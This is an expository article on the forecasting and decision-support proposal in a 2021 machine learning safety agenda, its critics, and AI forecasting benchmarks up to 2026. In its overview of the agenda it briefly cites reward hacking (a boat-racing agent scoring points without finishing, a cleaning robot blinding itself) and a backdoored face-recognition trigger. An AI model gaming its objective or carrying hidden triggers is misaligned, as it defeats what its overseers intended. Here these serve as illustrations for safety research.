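# Improved epistemics in the 2021 machine learning safety agenda: forecasting and better decisions as safety research

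## What was the 2021 agenda, and where did epistemics fit in it?

Machine learning (ML) is the branch of artificial intelligence in which systems learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. In September 2021, the survey *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and two colleagues, 2021) sorted the field's open safety problems into four areas. The fourth included an unusual suggestion, under the heading "Improved Epistemics and Decision Making", that ML researchers should build tools to help political leaders and military command centres foresee events and make good decisions.

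Dan Hendrycks was then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, where Jacob Steinhardt was one of his advisers. Nicholas Carlini worked at Google and John Schulman at OpenAI. Hendrycks was directing the Center for AI Safety by the time he summarised the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (Hendrycks, 2023).

The four defined ML safety as "ML research aimed at making the adoption of ML more beneficial", and they emphasized dangers that are far in the future or in the "long tail". Long-tail risks come from individually rare events that sometimes have enormous effects, such as a financial crash or a pandemic. They narrowed their focus to problems that more capable systems would probably make worse, or that looked likely to get harder during the 2020s. Because the definition refers to adoption, and people can adopt a reliable technology badly, it can include research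 that leaves the model itself unchanged.

Hendrycks and his co-authors argued for working on safety in 2021, before the dangerous systems existed. One argument came from aircraft engineering, where a report for the US Department of Defense had estimated that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its development. Another was about competition. Boeing made unsafe design choices in the 737 MAX to keep pace with competitors, and two crashes within five months killed 346 people. Hendrycks and his co-authors expected similar pressure on companies that build ML systems, and doubted that regulators would act before a catastrophe.

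The 2021 agenda was written for ordinary ML researchers, most of whom had little interest in speculation about superhuman machines. In a comment for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, Hendrycks said that he wanted more than a third of the ML research community to work on safety. To avoid putting readers off, the authors left out the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and mostly kept the risk of human extinction implicit. The agenda reads as a list of engineering projects, and this approach shaped how they presented even the advice to heads of government.

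### The four areas

Robustness research aims to build models that withstand unusual events and deliberate attacks. One example in the agenda is a self-driving car, which has to recognise a stop sign that is tilted or half hidden but ignore one printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer.

Monitoring research gives the people who run a model ways to notice danger. Suppose an attacker has tampered with the training of a facial recognition system that controls a building's door, so that it works normally except that it lets in anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. A good monitoring tool would find this hidden trigger before the building's owner relied on the system.

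Alignment researchers try to give a model goals that match what people want. In one boat-racing game, the designers used points as a stand-in for winning. A program trained to maximise points learned to score well without finishing the race. It drove the wrong way, caught fire and rammed other boats.

Systemic safety research uses ML to reduce dangers in the setting where people run ML systems, such as a computer network or a ministry, whereas research on robustness, monitoring and alignment tries to fix the model itself. For example, a well-aligned model may run on a server with ordinary software bugs, and an intruder who exploits one can take control of whatever the model controls. Researchers could therefore train other models to find and patch insecure code.

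Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate the division in a footnote about a wet floor. They treat risk as the product of how common a hazard is, how much people are exposed to it, and how badly it hurts them. A fan that dries the floor faster corresponds to systemic safety, and a warning sign, if people heed it, corresponds to monitoring. Robustness corresponds to young adults being harmed less by a fall than the elderly. Alignment has no counterpart in this example; they add only that it makes a system inherently less hazardous.

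They also used a model from accident research to explain why a research community should want all four areas at once. The psychologist James Reason compared the defences of a complex organisation to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in it. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes the holes as opening and closing at random, with harm occurring when they happen to line up. Reason's model shifted attention from the person who made a mistake to the organisation around them.

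In the 2021 version of the Swiss cheese model, the slices are areas of safety research. Even if researchers solved alignment and gave a model exactly the right goal, an event unlike anything in its training data could still lead it to pursue the wrong one, an attacker could still break into the software underneath it, and somebody would still have to watch for malicious users. The paper describes the drawing as highly simplified, and it doesn't show how failures in different areas can share a cause. Randomly placed holes seldom line up, but a single bad decision at the top of an organisation can open holes in several slices at once. For example, managers in a hurry may skip the robustness tests and ignore the alarms in the same week. On that view, epistemics matters to safety because the judgement of institutions affects how well the other safeguards work.

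### What the paper added to the agenda of 2016

The natural comparison is with the best-known earlier list of this kind, which Steinhardt and Schulman had also helped to write. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, confined themselves to accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that arises from poor design. They illustrated five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

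- It knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route (negative side effects).
- It switches off its own vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking).
- It must decide what to throw away although it can only occasionally ask people whether they have lost anything (scalable oversight).
- It tries out mopping techniques and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet (safe exploration).
- It carries habits from the office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

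In every case the fault lies in the robot's objective or in how it learned, not in its surroundings. Near the end, Amodei and colleagues listed privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy as related problems, gave each a one-line question, and said that research on them had "both urgency and great promise". But these were other researchers' subjects, and none became one of the five problems.

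Five years later, Hendrycks and his co-authors kept much of the older material under robustness and alignment. They added problems that had emerged with very large models, such as abilities that appear unexpectedly as a model grows, and included risks in the settings where people deploy ML. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also describes the 2021 survey as broader than the earlier work, with questions about monitoring and systemic effects.

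Researchers were already studying AI's wider effects before *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* appeared in 2021. Stuart Russell and others had published research priorities in 2015 that included AI's effect on the economy, and by 2021 AI policy was a field of its own. The 2021 paper's new contribution was to try to turn some of these concerns into projects for ML engineers, using the methods they already had. The paper acknowledged that technical fixes have limits here and that safe deployment would also need policy and governance work. It concentrated on experiments because its expected readers were mostly technical.

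Later work adopted some of the agenda's vocabulary. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) names systemic safety, monitoring, robustness and alignment as the key approaches to making AI safe and secure. The use of these four labels is little evidence that anyone did the work under each of them.

### From External Safety to Systemic Safety

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* called its fourth area "External Safety" in its first version, dated 28 September 2021. Hendrycks used that name in his newsletter comment, where he described the section as technical research for reducing "Governance" risks. In the last of the five versions in the paper's submission record, dated 16 June 2022, the area is called "Systemic Safety", though a few traces of the old name survive, including a remark that "external safety issues can make technologies unsafe". The new name suits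 the argument better because "external" suggests something beyond a safety researcher's job, whereas the paper argues that a model and its surroundings form one system that can fail as a whole.

The agenda developed two parts of the area. The first, ML for cybersecurity, covers models that detect intruders, find vulnerabilities or repair code, and the agenda asked researchers to keep to clearly defensive techniques. The second, the epistemics proposal, would use ML to forecast events and point out considerations that a decision-maker has missed. The agenda labelled this proposal "Informed Decision Making" in its diagrams and tables and introduced it as "a speculative approach".

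The list was open-ended, and Hendrycks and colleagues named two possible additions: tools that help regulators audit the ML industry, and the use of ML to help people cooperate. Soon afterwards, in a post for a series called Pragmatic AI Safety, Hendrycks and a co-author listed "Cooperative AI" with cyberdefence and "ML for Improving Epistemics". The website of the ML Safety research community listed the same three topics. Neither list included auditing tools.

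A table in the paper's appendix matches each of the agenda's twelve problems with the kinds of risk that progress on it would directly reduce. Informed decision making has ticks for the organisations that operate ML systems, for society's institutions and for the longer-term future. It has no tick for the near-term reliability of individual systems, so the authors did not expect progress on it to directly make a model behave better. Two alignment problems about human values also lack that tick.

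The other table rates each problem from one to three dots for importance, neglectedness (how little research it gets) and tractability (how much progress one can expect). Informed decision making received two dots for all three. Cybersecurity also received two for importance, but three for neglectedness and tractability. The ratings are meant as a rough snapshot, and they don't suggest that better decision-making was the centre of the agenda.

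### What epistemics and forecasting mean

A person's or institution's epistemics are its habits for finding out what is true, including which evidence it collects, whom it listens to, how sure it becomes and how readily it changes its mind. A health ministry that notices an outbreak early and revises its estimates as cases come in has good epistemics. If officials report only what the minister wants to hear, the ministry's epistemics are bad even if its guess happens to be right.

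Forecasting became the most concrete part of the proposal largely because forecasts are easier to measure than habits. The proposal concerns judgmental forecasting. An electricity company can predict tomorrow's demand by extrapolating from years of hourly readings, but nobody can predict that way whether two countries will sign a ceasefire before June. A forecaster has to weigh news reports, precedents and the interests of the parties, and then state a probability. The 2021 agenda focuses on forecasts of this kind about political, epidemiological and industrial events over the next few months or years, using scattered sources in different formats.

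A single forecast of 70% is hard to call right or wrong, since the estimate may have been sensible even if the event doesn't happen. A long series of forecasts can be judged by its calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration has two roles in the agenda. Under monitoring, researchers want any model to be calibrated so that a human operator knows when to trust its output and when to override it. Under systemic safety, calibration is one of the standards for judging forecasts about the world.

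The usual summary measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over all questions, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. On a single question, a forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

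Because the error is squared, forecasters score best, on average, by stating the probability they actually believe. If an event's true chance is 70%, someone who says 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Saying 90% worsens the expected score to 0.25, the same as always answering 50%, and claiming certainty worsens it to 0.30.

The Brier score also rewards forecasters for distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones, which calibration does not measure. Suppose it rains on three days out of ten. One forecaster says 30% every morning, which does not help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. Another says 75% on four mornings, three of which turn wet, and 0% on the other six, which all stay dry. Both are perfectly calibrated over the ten days, but the second has a better Brier score, 0.075 compared with 0.21.

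## What did the agenda ask researchers to build, and why would that make AI safer?

The case for improved epistemics takes up one short subsection of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. In it, Hendrycks and his co-authors asked for two tools, a machine forecaster and a machine adviser. They meant both for political leaders and military command centres. They did not set out their reasoning step by step, but it rests on four premises:

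1. A reliable AI system is still unsafe if the institutions that steer it decide badly.
2. Those institutions make their gravest decisions in crises.
3. Better forecasts and better questions improve such decisions.
4. Machine learning can supply both.

If all four hold, ML researchers can make a dangerous system safer without changing the system at all.

### What the Cold War example supports

The paper uses nuclear weapons as an example of a reliable technology that is dangerous because the people controlling it are unreliable. The weapons work as designed, yet misunderstanding and political turbulence led to several close calls during the Cold War. Similarly, a perfectly obedient AI system would still carry out a foolish order, so research on models cannot guarantee safety by itself.

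The history is more complicated than the paper's summary. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported American missile launches that had not happened, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. His decision supports the agenda's interest in judgement, because it contained a danger that a machine had caused. But the false alarm is also a warning about the agenda's remedy, since a forecasting system in a command centre could raise false alarms too.

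The analogy also leaves out what leaders want. Hendrycks and his co-authors hoped to "correct misperceptions" and reduce "inadvertent escalation". This treats catastrophe as an error that clear-sighted leaders would avoid, but some leaders knowingly make dangerous decisions. An accurate forecasting tool would help a government that wants a war decide when to start it, and if only one side in a confrontation has such a tool, the other side has a new reason to be afraid. The subsection does not discuss who should receive the tools.

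The premise about crises has less support. The agenda states that the most pivotal decisions come in times of crisis, and it predicts that future crises will be similarly risky as militaries put ML into weapons. But it also argues, from aircraft engineering, that most decisions critical to safety come early in development, when there is no crisis. The equivalent decisions for AI may be how long to test a model or whether to release it this year. Regulators who have months to make these decisions need different tools from a president who has hours to respond to a crisis.

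*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) gives a better reason for researchers to think about crises. People in an emergency use whatever ideas and methods already exist, so work done beforehand can have a disproportionate effect. On this view, users need to trust a forecasting tool well before the emergency.

Timing is also a problem for the premise that forecasts improve these decisions. The agenda's forecasts look months or years ahead, whereas the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 lasted thirteen days. A leader choosing between a naval blockade and an air strike also needs to know what would follow from each, and a single probability of war doesn't show that. The agenda's diagram does mention forecasting "events and effects", and its pages on calibration suggest a suitable format, in which a model gives event A a 60% chance if event B happens and 25% if it does not.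 Such conditional forecasts are more useful to a leader but harder to check, because the leader takes only one option and the forecasts about the others can't be compared with what happens. Whether leaders act on good forecasts is a separate, empirical question.

The authors noted that some forecasts were "starting to incorporate ML" and cited a 2021 experiment by the US military commands responsible for defending North America. They reasoned that a human forecaster struggles to combine scattered sources, while a model could read more of them, work faster, weigh several perspectives and be nonpartisan. These were hopes more than findings, and the paper's citation for greater accuracy is a 1982 study of crises over Berlin, decades older than the technology. The hope that a model would be nonpartisan seems the weakest, because models learn from text that partisan people wrote. In 2022 Hendrycks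 and a co-author still described the task as "fairly outside the capabilities of current models".

### A forecaster tested on past events

Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed to test the forecaster on pivotal historical events, giving it only data from before each event. A researcher might train a model on text written before January 2022, ask it whether Russia would invade Ukraine by the end of March, and score the probability it gives. The answers to thousands of such questions are already known, so researchers can test the forecaster without waiting years.

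The agenda describes this test in one sentence, which states the rule about dates but doesn't explain how to enforce it. Language models are trained on web pages, and a page first published in 2021 may contain a paragraph, added in 2023, that gives the answer. A model trained on that paragraph can recall the answer, so its score doesn't measure its ability to forecast.

Choosing the questions takes just as much care. People call an event pivotal because they know how it turned out. If a researcher tests a model only on wars that broke out, a model that predicts war every time will get a perfect score. A fair test also has to include crises that ended without war, most of which are harder to find in history books.

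The rarest events matter most to the agenda, but forecasts of them are the hardest to test. One criticism listed in *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, a 2022 post by Hendrycks and a co-author, is that a benchmark would need decades of historical data to measure how well a model predicts extreme risks. Suppose a model gives a 1% chance to each of a hundred independent disasters when the true chance of each is 3%. The model is underestimating the danger threefold, yet there is about a one in five chance that no more than one disaster happens, which would make its forecasts look accurate. Telling 1% from 3% with confidence takes several hundred questions about comparable disasters, and there have been far fewer great-power wars than that.

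### An adviser that raises questions

A forecaster can only answer the questions it is given, so the agenda also called for a system that would "identify questions worth asking" and raise crucial considerations, meaning facts or questions that would change a decision if the decision-maker thought of them.

The Cuban Missile Crisis is an example, though not one the paper uses. American officials weighing an invasion of Cuba did not know that Soviet troops there already had tactical nuclear warheads. A precise estimate of the invasion's chance of success would have been little help if it left out the warheads. A good adviser would have asked what would happen if the defenders had such weapons and could use them.

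According to Hendrycks and his co-authors, a model could advise officials because it can learn from far more historical cases than any official remembers. In its simpler form, the adviser would find similar past situations and supply statistics such as base rates, which show how often a given kind of event has happened. A minister considering sanctions could see how often earlier sanctions had changed a government's behaviour. Later versions might identify the people a decision affects, propose ways to measure success, suggest options nobody had raised and point out the trade-offs between them.

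The agenda proposes no test for the adviser. Researchers can eventually check a forecast against the outcome, but they have no definitive list of the considerations a cabinet ought to have discussed. A longer list of suggestions isn't necessarily better, since a model can easily produce two hundred and bury the important one. Researchers could ask experts to judge the suggestions, or check whether a model working from the documents of 1962 raises the possibility of tactical warheads. Both methods require someone to already know the right consideration.

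In 2022, Hendrycks and a co-author added another job, which was to spot inconsistencies in a leader's thinking. This work is easier to check. For example, if a president believes that a strike will probably provoke retaliation but approves a plan that works only if there is none, anyone can see the contradiction.

The two tools can also be used together. The questions and answers in *Systemic Safety*, part of a later textbook called the AI Safety Book, describe AI that both combines information for a forecast and prompts human forecasters to consider risks they might have overlooked. In this arrangement, a person still decides the final probability.

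### The authors' own warnings

Hendrycks and his co-authors called their approach "speculative" and qualified nearly every benefit with "could" or "potentially". They also warned that people might rely too much on an accurate forecasting tool, and that the way it presents its results might encourage them to take risks.

In discussing over-reliance, the agenda cited an article from the journal *Injury Prevention* about risk compensation, the idea that people behave less carefully when they feel better protected. A driver with better brakes may follow the next car more closely and lose some of the added safety. A government with a trusted forecaster might similarly keep smaller emergency stocks because it expects to be warned.

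Some experimental evidence supports the worry about risk-taking. *First you predict, then you take risks*, by the investment writer Klement, describes a 2023 study by Brown and colleagues in which people forecast sequences of numbers and then chose how many boxes to open in a task that measured their appetite for risk. Those who had forecast easy sequences became more confident in their forecasting than those who had forecast hard ones, and they went on to take more risk. This suggests that a run of easy successes prepares people poorly for a hard decision, but it is only indirect evidence about the agenda's tool, because the participants made their own forecasts, whereas a leader would receive them from a machine.

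An appendix table in the 2021 paper matches each research problem with the hazards that progress on it would reduce. Informed decision making has ticks for risks that people know about but understand poorly, risks that nobody has identified, dangers that emerge as a system grows, and long-tail events. The only hazard without a tick is "Adversaries & Deception", which is surprising because the proposal is for military command centres, where enemies have a strong incentive to feed false information to a forecasting system.

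### The restatements of 2022

The proposal appeared twice more in 2022, in the post *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* and in an appendix to *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. The two versions share most of their wording. Both discuss existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or permanent damage to humanity's prospects, more openly than the 2021 paper does.

They define the area as improving the decisions of political leaders and no longer mention command centres. They also replace the general reference to the Cold War with the Cuban Missile Crisis, as an example of a time when emotions were strong and leaders had to decide very quickly. Both call the area "tentative" because the authors would value it less if such work turned out to make models more capable in general.

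The main new motive is the threat of persuasive AI. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe a hazard they call eroded epistemics, in which personalised disinformation and highly persuasive machine-written arguments make people less rational. They say that ML for improving epistemics "can directly counteract this failure mode", but don't explain how. The 2021 tools were meant to help leaders who have too little time and too many documents, whereas leaders who are targets of manipulation need help deciding which documents to believe. The tool would also talk to those leaders every day, so anyone who gained control of it would have an excellent means of persuading them.

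*Open Problems in AI X-Risk* adds that a company or government may release an AI system too early because it overestimates a rival's progress, and that better forecasts could correct this mistake. This is one of the most convincing uses in any of the three documents because the error is factual, the decision-maker has weeks or months to reconsider, and the decision is directly about AI. The post also acknowledges that work in this area "would not solve any fundamental problems in AI safety on its own".

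*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* defends work that improves safety indirectly. Hendrycks and Mazeika draw on modern accident research, which treats safety as a property of a whole organisation, and argue that it is simplistic to demand a direct link between each piece of research and a particular failure. They list "leadership epistemics" among the factors that influence accidents, along with safety culture and competitive pressure. They say better epistemics would make conflict less likely, which would weaken the case for AI weapons.

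That is a reasonable way to think about accidents, but it makes the proposal hard to refute, since almost anything that improves government might somehow reduce AI risk. One question in the paper's own questionnaire for judging safety research is whether an approach depends strongly on human reliability. The epistemics tools do depend on it, because a leader can ignore even an excellent forecast.

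None of the three documents calls for tools to help the public deliberate. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* mentions "collective decision-making", but only as something that disinformation could undermine. The closest match in the three documents is a definition of leadership epistemics that includes "the quality of an organization's collective intelligence". The idea that the 2021 agenda called for better collective decision-making, with tools for citizens or online communities, is a later and broader interpretation.

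### Taleb's objection

For its warning about risk-taking, the agenda cites *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (Taleb and Tetlock, 2013). Nassim Nicholas Taleb is a former options trader who writes about rare and extreme events. Philip Tetlock is a psychologist who studies forecasting tournaments. His research made known the "superforecasters", people who forecast world events much more accurately than most. The paper distinguishes yes-or-no predictions from real exposures, in which the amount of harm can vary enormously.

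Their paper uses the First World War as an example. Early in the twentieth century, a few observers saw that Europe's great powers might go to war, but virtually nobody foresaw that the war would kill twenty million people. A forecaster who had given war a 90% chance in 1914 would have had an excellent Brier score without preparing anyone for the scale of the war.

Only Taleb went further, writing in *Antifragile* (2012) that "forecasts induce risk taking" and comparing them to pollution. *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* includes a version of his argument among its criticisms: relying on forecasts leaves people more exposed to extreme events and gives them a false sense of security.

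The mathematical version of the objection is in Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*. Let K be a threshold, such as a million deaths, and let P(K) be the probability that a war kills more people than that. The expected number of deaths from wars above the threshold is

G(K) = K × P(K) + ∫ P(x) dx, where the integral runs from K upwards.

The product K × P(K) counts every such war as if it killed exactly K people, and the integral adds the deaths beyond K. A forecaster who answers the yes-or-no question estimates only P(K), not the integral.

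How much this matters depends on how quickly wars become rarer as they get larger. Extreme events are usually modeled with a Pareto distribution, in which P(x), the probability of a war that kills more than x people, is proportional to x raised to the power −α. A low value of α, the tail index, means a "fat tail", in which enormous events are not much rarer than large ones. When α is above 1, the integral of P(x) from a threshold K upward is K × P(K) / (α − 1), and adding K × P(K) gives the expected toll from wars above that threshold. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a war that kills more than a million people. The expected toll from such wars is 75,000 if α = 3 and 550,000 if α = 1.1. A forecaster who says 5% receives the same score in either case, even though the expected toll is more than seven times as high in the second.

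When α is 1 or less, the formula gives an infinite expected toll. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, report an estimate below 1 for deaths in pandemics and describe wars as similar. The size of the human population limits the real toll, but the average of past disasters is still a very poor guide to the next. Even when α is about 1.13, they calculate, an average needs a hundred trillion observations to be as reliable as one from thirty observations of a bell curve. They advise studying the shape of the tail and taking precautions early. The Dutch, for example, build their dykes for extreme sea levels, including levels nobody has yet recorded, rather than for the average.

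Forecasts can change what happens. If a model forecasts a war and diplomats act on the forecast to prevent it, the forecast counts as an error in the model's record. A tool that improved decisions, as the 2021 agenda proposed, could therefore score worse than one that everybody ignored.

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) give the best reply in *False Dichotomy Alert*. They say the tournaments were never meant to measure extreme risks. The US intelligence agencies that sponsored them wanted questions that would soon have an answer, and chose events with roughly a 10% to 90% chance of happening. More importantly, they argue that precaution requires probabilities. Serious preparation is expensive, so governments can't prepare for every imagined catastrophe and must judge which are more likely. Without such judgements, anyone with a frightening enough story could block a technology, such as genetically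 modified crops or a particle accelerator.

Better forecasters also raise fewer false alarms. In an illustration based loosely on tournament results, Tetlock and colleagues suppose that a government wants to catch half of all real threats. It must accept false alarms in 31% of harmless cases with ordinary forecasters, but in only 16% with superforecasters. How many false alarms to tolerate remains a political choice. Small events can also warn of large ones, as when a minor naval clash precedes a serious confrontation. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent American president would have done in the autumn of 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%.

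A forecast that the risk of a pandemic has risen tenfold is a good reason to buy masks. In their rejoinder, Taleb and colleagues considered a much smaller change and asked whether refining the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would make a difference in any practical situation. It probably would not, but that example is hardly a fair test of forecasting in general.

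Tetlock and colleagues concede that they expect the benefit of their methods to "fall toward zero for increasingly rare events", and nobody had tested where the decline begins. Part of the difficulty is that the Brier score hardly distinguishes between a forecaster who gave a disaster a 1% chance and one who gave it 0.01%. If the disaster happens, the first scores 0.98 and the second almost exactly 1. They suggest a logarithmic score for such questions, which would give the first forecaster a penalty of 4.6 and the second 9.2, but forecasters would still have few disasters to learn from.

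The reply rebuts the claim that forecasting is useless for managing risk. It gives much less support to the hope in the 2021 agenda that a forecaster would help with long-tail events, because Tetlock and colleagues expect the least improvement in those cases.

Taleb's argument favours the adviser, the tool for which the agenda proposed no test. In the essay *Learning to Expect the Unexpected*, he wrote that the attacks of 11 September 2001 would probably not have happened if people had thought them conceivable the day before, because airliners would have had locks on their cockpit doors. To fit the locks, people needed to think of the danger in time, but they did not need a precise probability for it.

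## How well can machines forecast world events now?

The best AI forecasters of late 2026 are about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. In late 2022, the best AI forecasters did only somewhat better than a coin toss. It is still largely unknown whether AI can forecast the events that mattered most to the 2021 agenda, such as wars and other rare disasters.

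### Autocast

The agenda proposed testing a forecaster on past events, using only data from before each one. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) introduced a benchmark called Autocast to do this. The team, which included Hendrycks and Steinhardt, cited the agenda for the idea that accurate forecasts could make ML safer.

Zou and colleagues collected 6,707 questions from three public forecasting tournaments: Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and CSET Foretell. Some were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a Tesla would demonstrate full autonomy before the end of 2021. Others offered several options, such as how many vacancies would arise on the US Supreme Court that year, or asked for a number or a date. Each question came with a daily record of the crowd forecast, which combines the forecasts of all participants. In an earlier dataset, paid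 online workers with no forecasting experience wrote the questions, many of which the team found ambiguous or meaningless.

To recreate what a forecaster could have known on a given day, the team gathered more than 200 gigabytes of news articles from 2016 to mid-2022 and sorted them by publication date. They also split the questions by date, training models on questions from before mid-2021 and testing them on questions that resolved during the following year. A random split would have given answers away, since a training question about whether "President Biden" will pass a stimulus bill reveals who won the 2020 election. The main language models, T5 and GPT-2, dated from 2019, so their original training data could not have covered the test events.

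Zou and colleagues compared models that saw only the question with models that could also retrieve news. In the simpler retrieval design, a search program picked the ten most relevant articles and T5 read the opening of each before answering. The other design read one article a day and revised its forecast each time, as people in a tournament do. It was trained to predict the average of the crowd's forecast for that day and the eventual outcome, so it learned from how people changed their minds as well as from what happened.

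The best model answered 65% of the true/false questions correctly, compared with 92% for the human crowd and 50% for guessing. On multiple-choice questions, the best model got 37% and the crowd 81%. News helped a little, since the best model without it got 61% of the true/false questions right. The crowd's 92% comes from its last forecast before each question closed, when many outcomes were nearly settled, though the models with access to news could also read it up to that point. Accuracy is also a crude measure for forecasts, because it counts 51% and 99% as the same answer.

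Autocast later became the basis of a prize competition. The paper's results are now mainly of historical interest because its largest model had 4.3 billion parameters, far fewer than the models that forecasters use today.

### How a language-model forecaster works

A current AI forecaster is usually an ordinary program, known as a scaffold, that calls a general-purpose language model many times. One question it might have to answer is whether OpenAI will file to sell shares to the public before 15 March 2026, which Metaculus included in a tournament that spring.

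The program begins by collecting evidence. It has a language model break the question into smaller ones, such as how long companies usually take to file after hiring banks, and write search queries for each. It sends the queries to news and web search services and discards old or irrelevant results. The start-up Cassi AI uses roughly this design, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026. In more elaborate versions, the model uses the first results to choose further searches. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring 2026 bot tournament, also takes screenshots of the web page that will settle the question.

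Next, the model weighs the evidence. Metaculus, the forecasting platform that runs the tournament, enters its own bots and gives them all nearly the same short prompt. The model has to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the answer could be no, and one way it could be yes. The prompt also includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. The model then gives a probability. Better scaffolds also calculate a base rate, for example from companies that were at the same stage in earlier years.

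The same model gives different answers on different runs, so the program repeats the process and combines the results. If five runs give 4%, 5%, 6%, 7% and 60%, the average is about 16%, but the median is 6% because it is less affected by the 60% run, which probably misread something. Combining helps less if every run relied on the same mistaken article. For that reason, the developer of nostreambot, the best open-source entry in spring 2026, included xAI's Grok, whose errors tend to differ from the other models' errors. Instead of taking a median, some systems have another model read all the arguments and settle large disagreements.

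The last step is a statistical correction. A common method is Platt scaling, which converts a raw probability p into an adjusted probability q:

ln(q / (1 − q)) = a × ln(p / (1 − p)) + b

The developer fits a and b to questions that have already resolved. If the program's forecasts have been too close to 50%, a comes out above 1 and the correction moves them further away. With a = 1.5 and b = 0, for example, 80% becomes 89%. Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of 11 of the platform's own analyses, reports that this correction improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. Many developers also cap forecasts so that the program never gives a probability close to 0% or 100%.

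Machine forecasts are cheap. In autumn 2025, the prize-winning bots called a language model about 28 times per question on average, and the fifteen best bots cost around $1.40 per question to run. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026).

Most developers use a model as the AI company supplies it, but some train a model further on questions whose outcomes are known. They pick an event that happened after the model's original training ended and supply only information from before the event. The model writes out its reasoning and a probability, and the training program scores the probability against the outcome. The program then adjusts the model to make reasoning that led to good scores more likely. A sensible forecast of 20% scores badly whenever the event happens, so a single outcome is an unreliable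 measure of the reasoning, and the method needs thousands of questions. Zou and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that people can't practise this way because they already know how the past turned out.

The start-up Mantic trained an open model from OpenAI this way and raised its score on Metaculus questions from 38.6 to 45.8, where 0 is the score for treating every answer as equally likely. That put it about level with Google's much stronger Gemini 3 Pro. Lightning Rod, another start-up, reported a Brier score of 0.179 for a model with 32 billion parameters, compared with 0.211 for a model seven times larger without this training. Both companies tested their models on past events, a method that can easily give wrong results.

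### Early claims of parity, and leaked answers

In September 2024, Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety announced a forecaster called FiveThirtyNine and described it as superhuman. On 177 past Metaculus questions, its Brier score was 0.0934, against 0.0952 for the human crowd (lower is better). Metaculus gives several reasons to doubt that the system is superhuman. Before Platt scaling, which recalibrates probabilities, the system had scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd, and nobody had applied the same correction to the crowd's forecasts. Danny Halawi, another researcher on AI forecasting, tried the system on different questions and could not reproduce the result.

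FiveThirtyNine may also have had access to some of the answers. Its developers limited its searches to pages from before each question closed, but search engines often get dates wrong. Telling a model to ignore outcomes in its training data doesn't work well either. *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, a paper in Metaculus's synthesis, measured a 52% gap in Brier score between models told to ignore the outcome and models whose training data didn't include it.

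The investment firm Bridgewater made a more careful attempt with its AIA Forecaster. On two sets of past questions, the system had a Brier score of 0.108, slightly better than the median superforecast's 0.111. Its developers checked for leaks and found them in 1.65% of search results. Because the system reads many results for each question, leaks could have affected a larger share of the questions. If they had given away the answers to only 3% of the questions, they could explain the system's entire lead. Bridgewater also ran a live trial on 64 prediction-market questions, but the developers acknowledged that it was too small to show whether the system differed from the market.

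The only complete protection against leaks is to ask about events that haven't happened yet. The two main sources of evidence on AI forecasting, ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments, both do this.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions. A program generates half of them from regularly updated data, such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and concern one-off events such as elections.

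Entrants join at different times and answer different questions, so their raw Brier scores aren't comparable. The institute estimates each question's difficulty from the scores of everyone who answered it, and adjusts each entrant's average for the difficulty of the questions they answered. This adjustment matters most for comparing models with people. Superforecasters last took part in 2024, so a model from 2026 never answers the same questions as they did. The two are compared through a chain of intermediate models, each of which shared questions with the next, and the institute warns that this comparison becomes less reliable with time.

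In October 2025 the best model had an adjusted Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). By then the typical member of the public ranked 22nd, down from second a year earlier. Extrapolating the models' progress in a straight line suggested they would match superforecasters in November 2026. In July 2026, however, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably reached parity already, and that Cassi's system had scored better than the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. A test of whether Cassi and the superforecasters differ in overall accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if they were equally good, a difference at least this large would appear by chance about 41% of the time. The differences between the superforecasters and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also not statistically significant.

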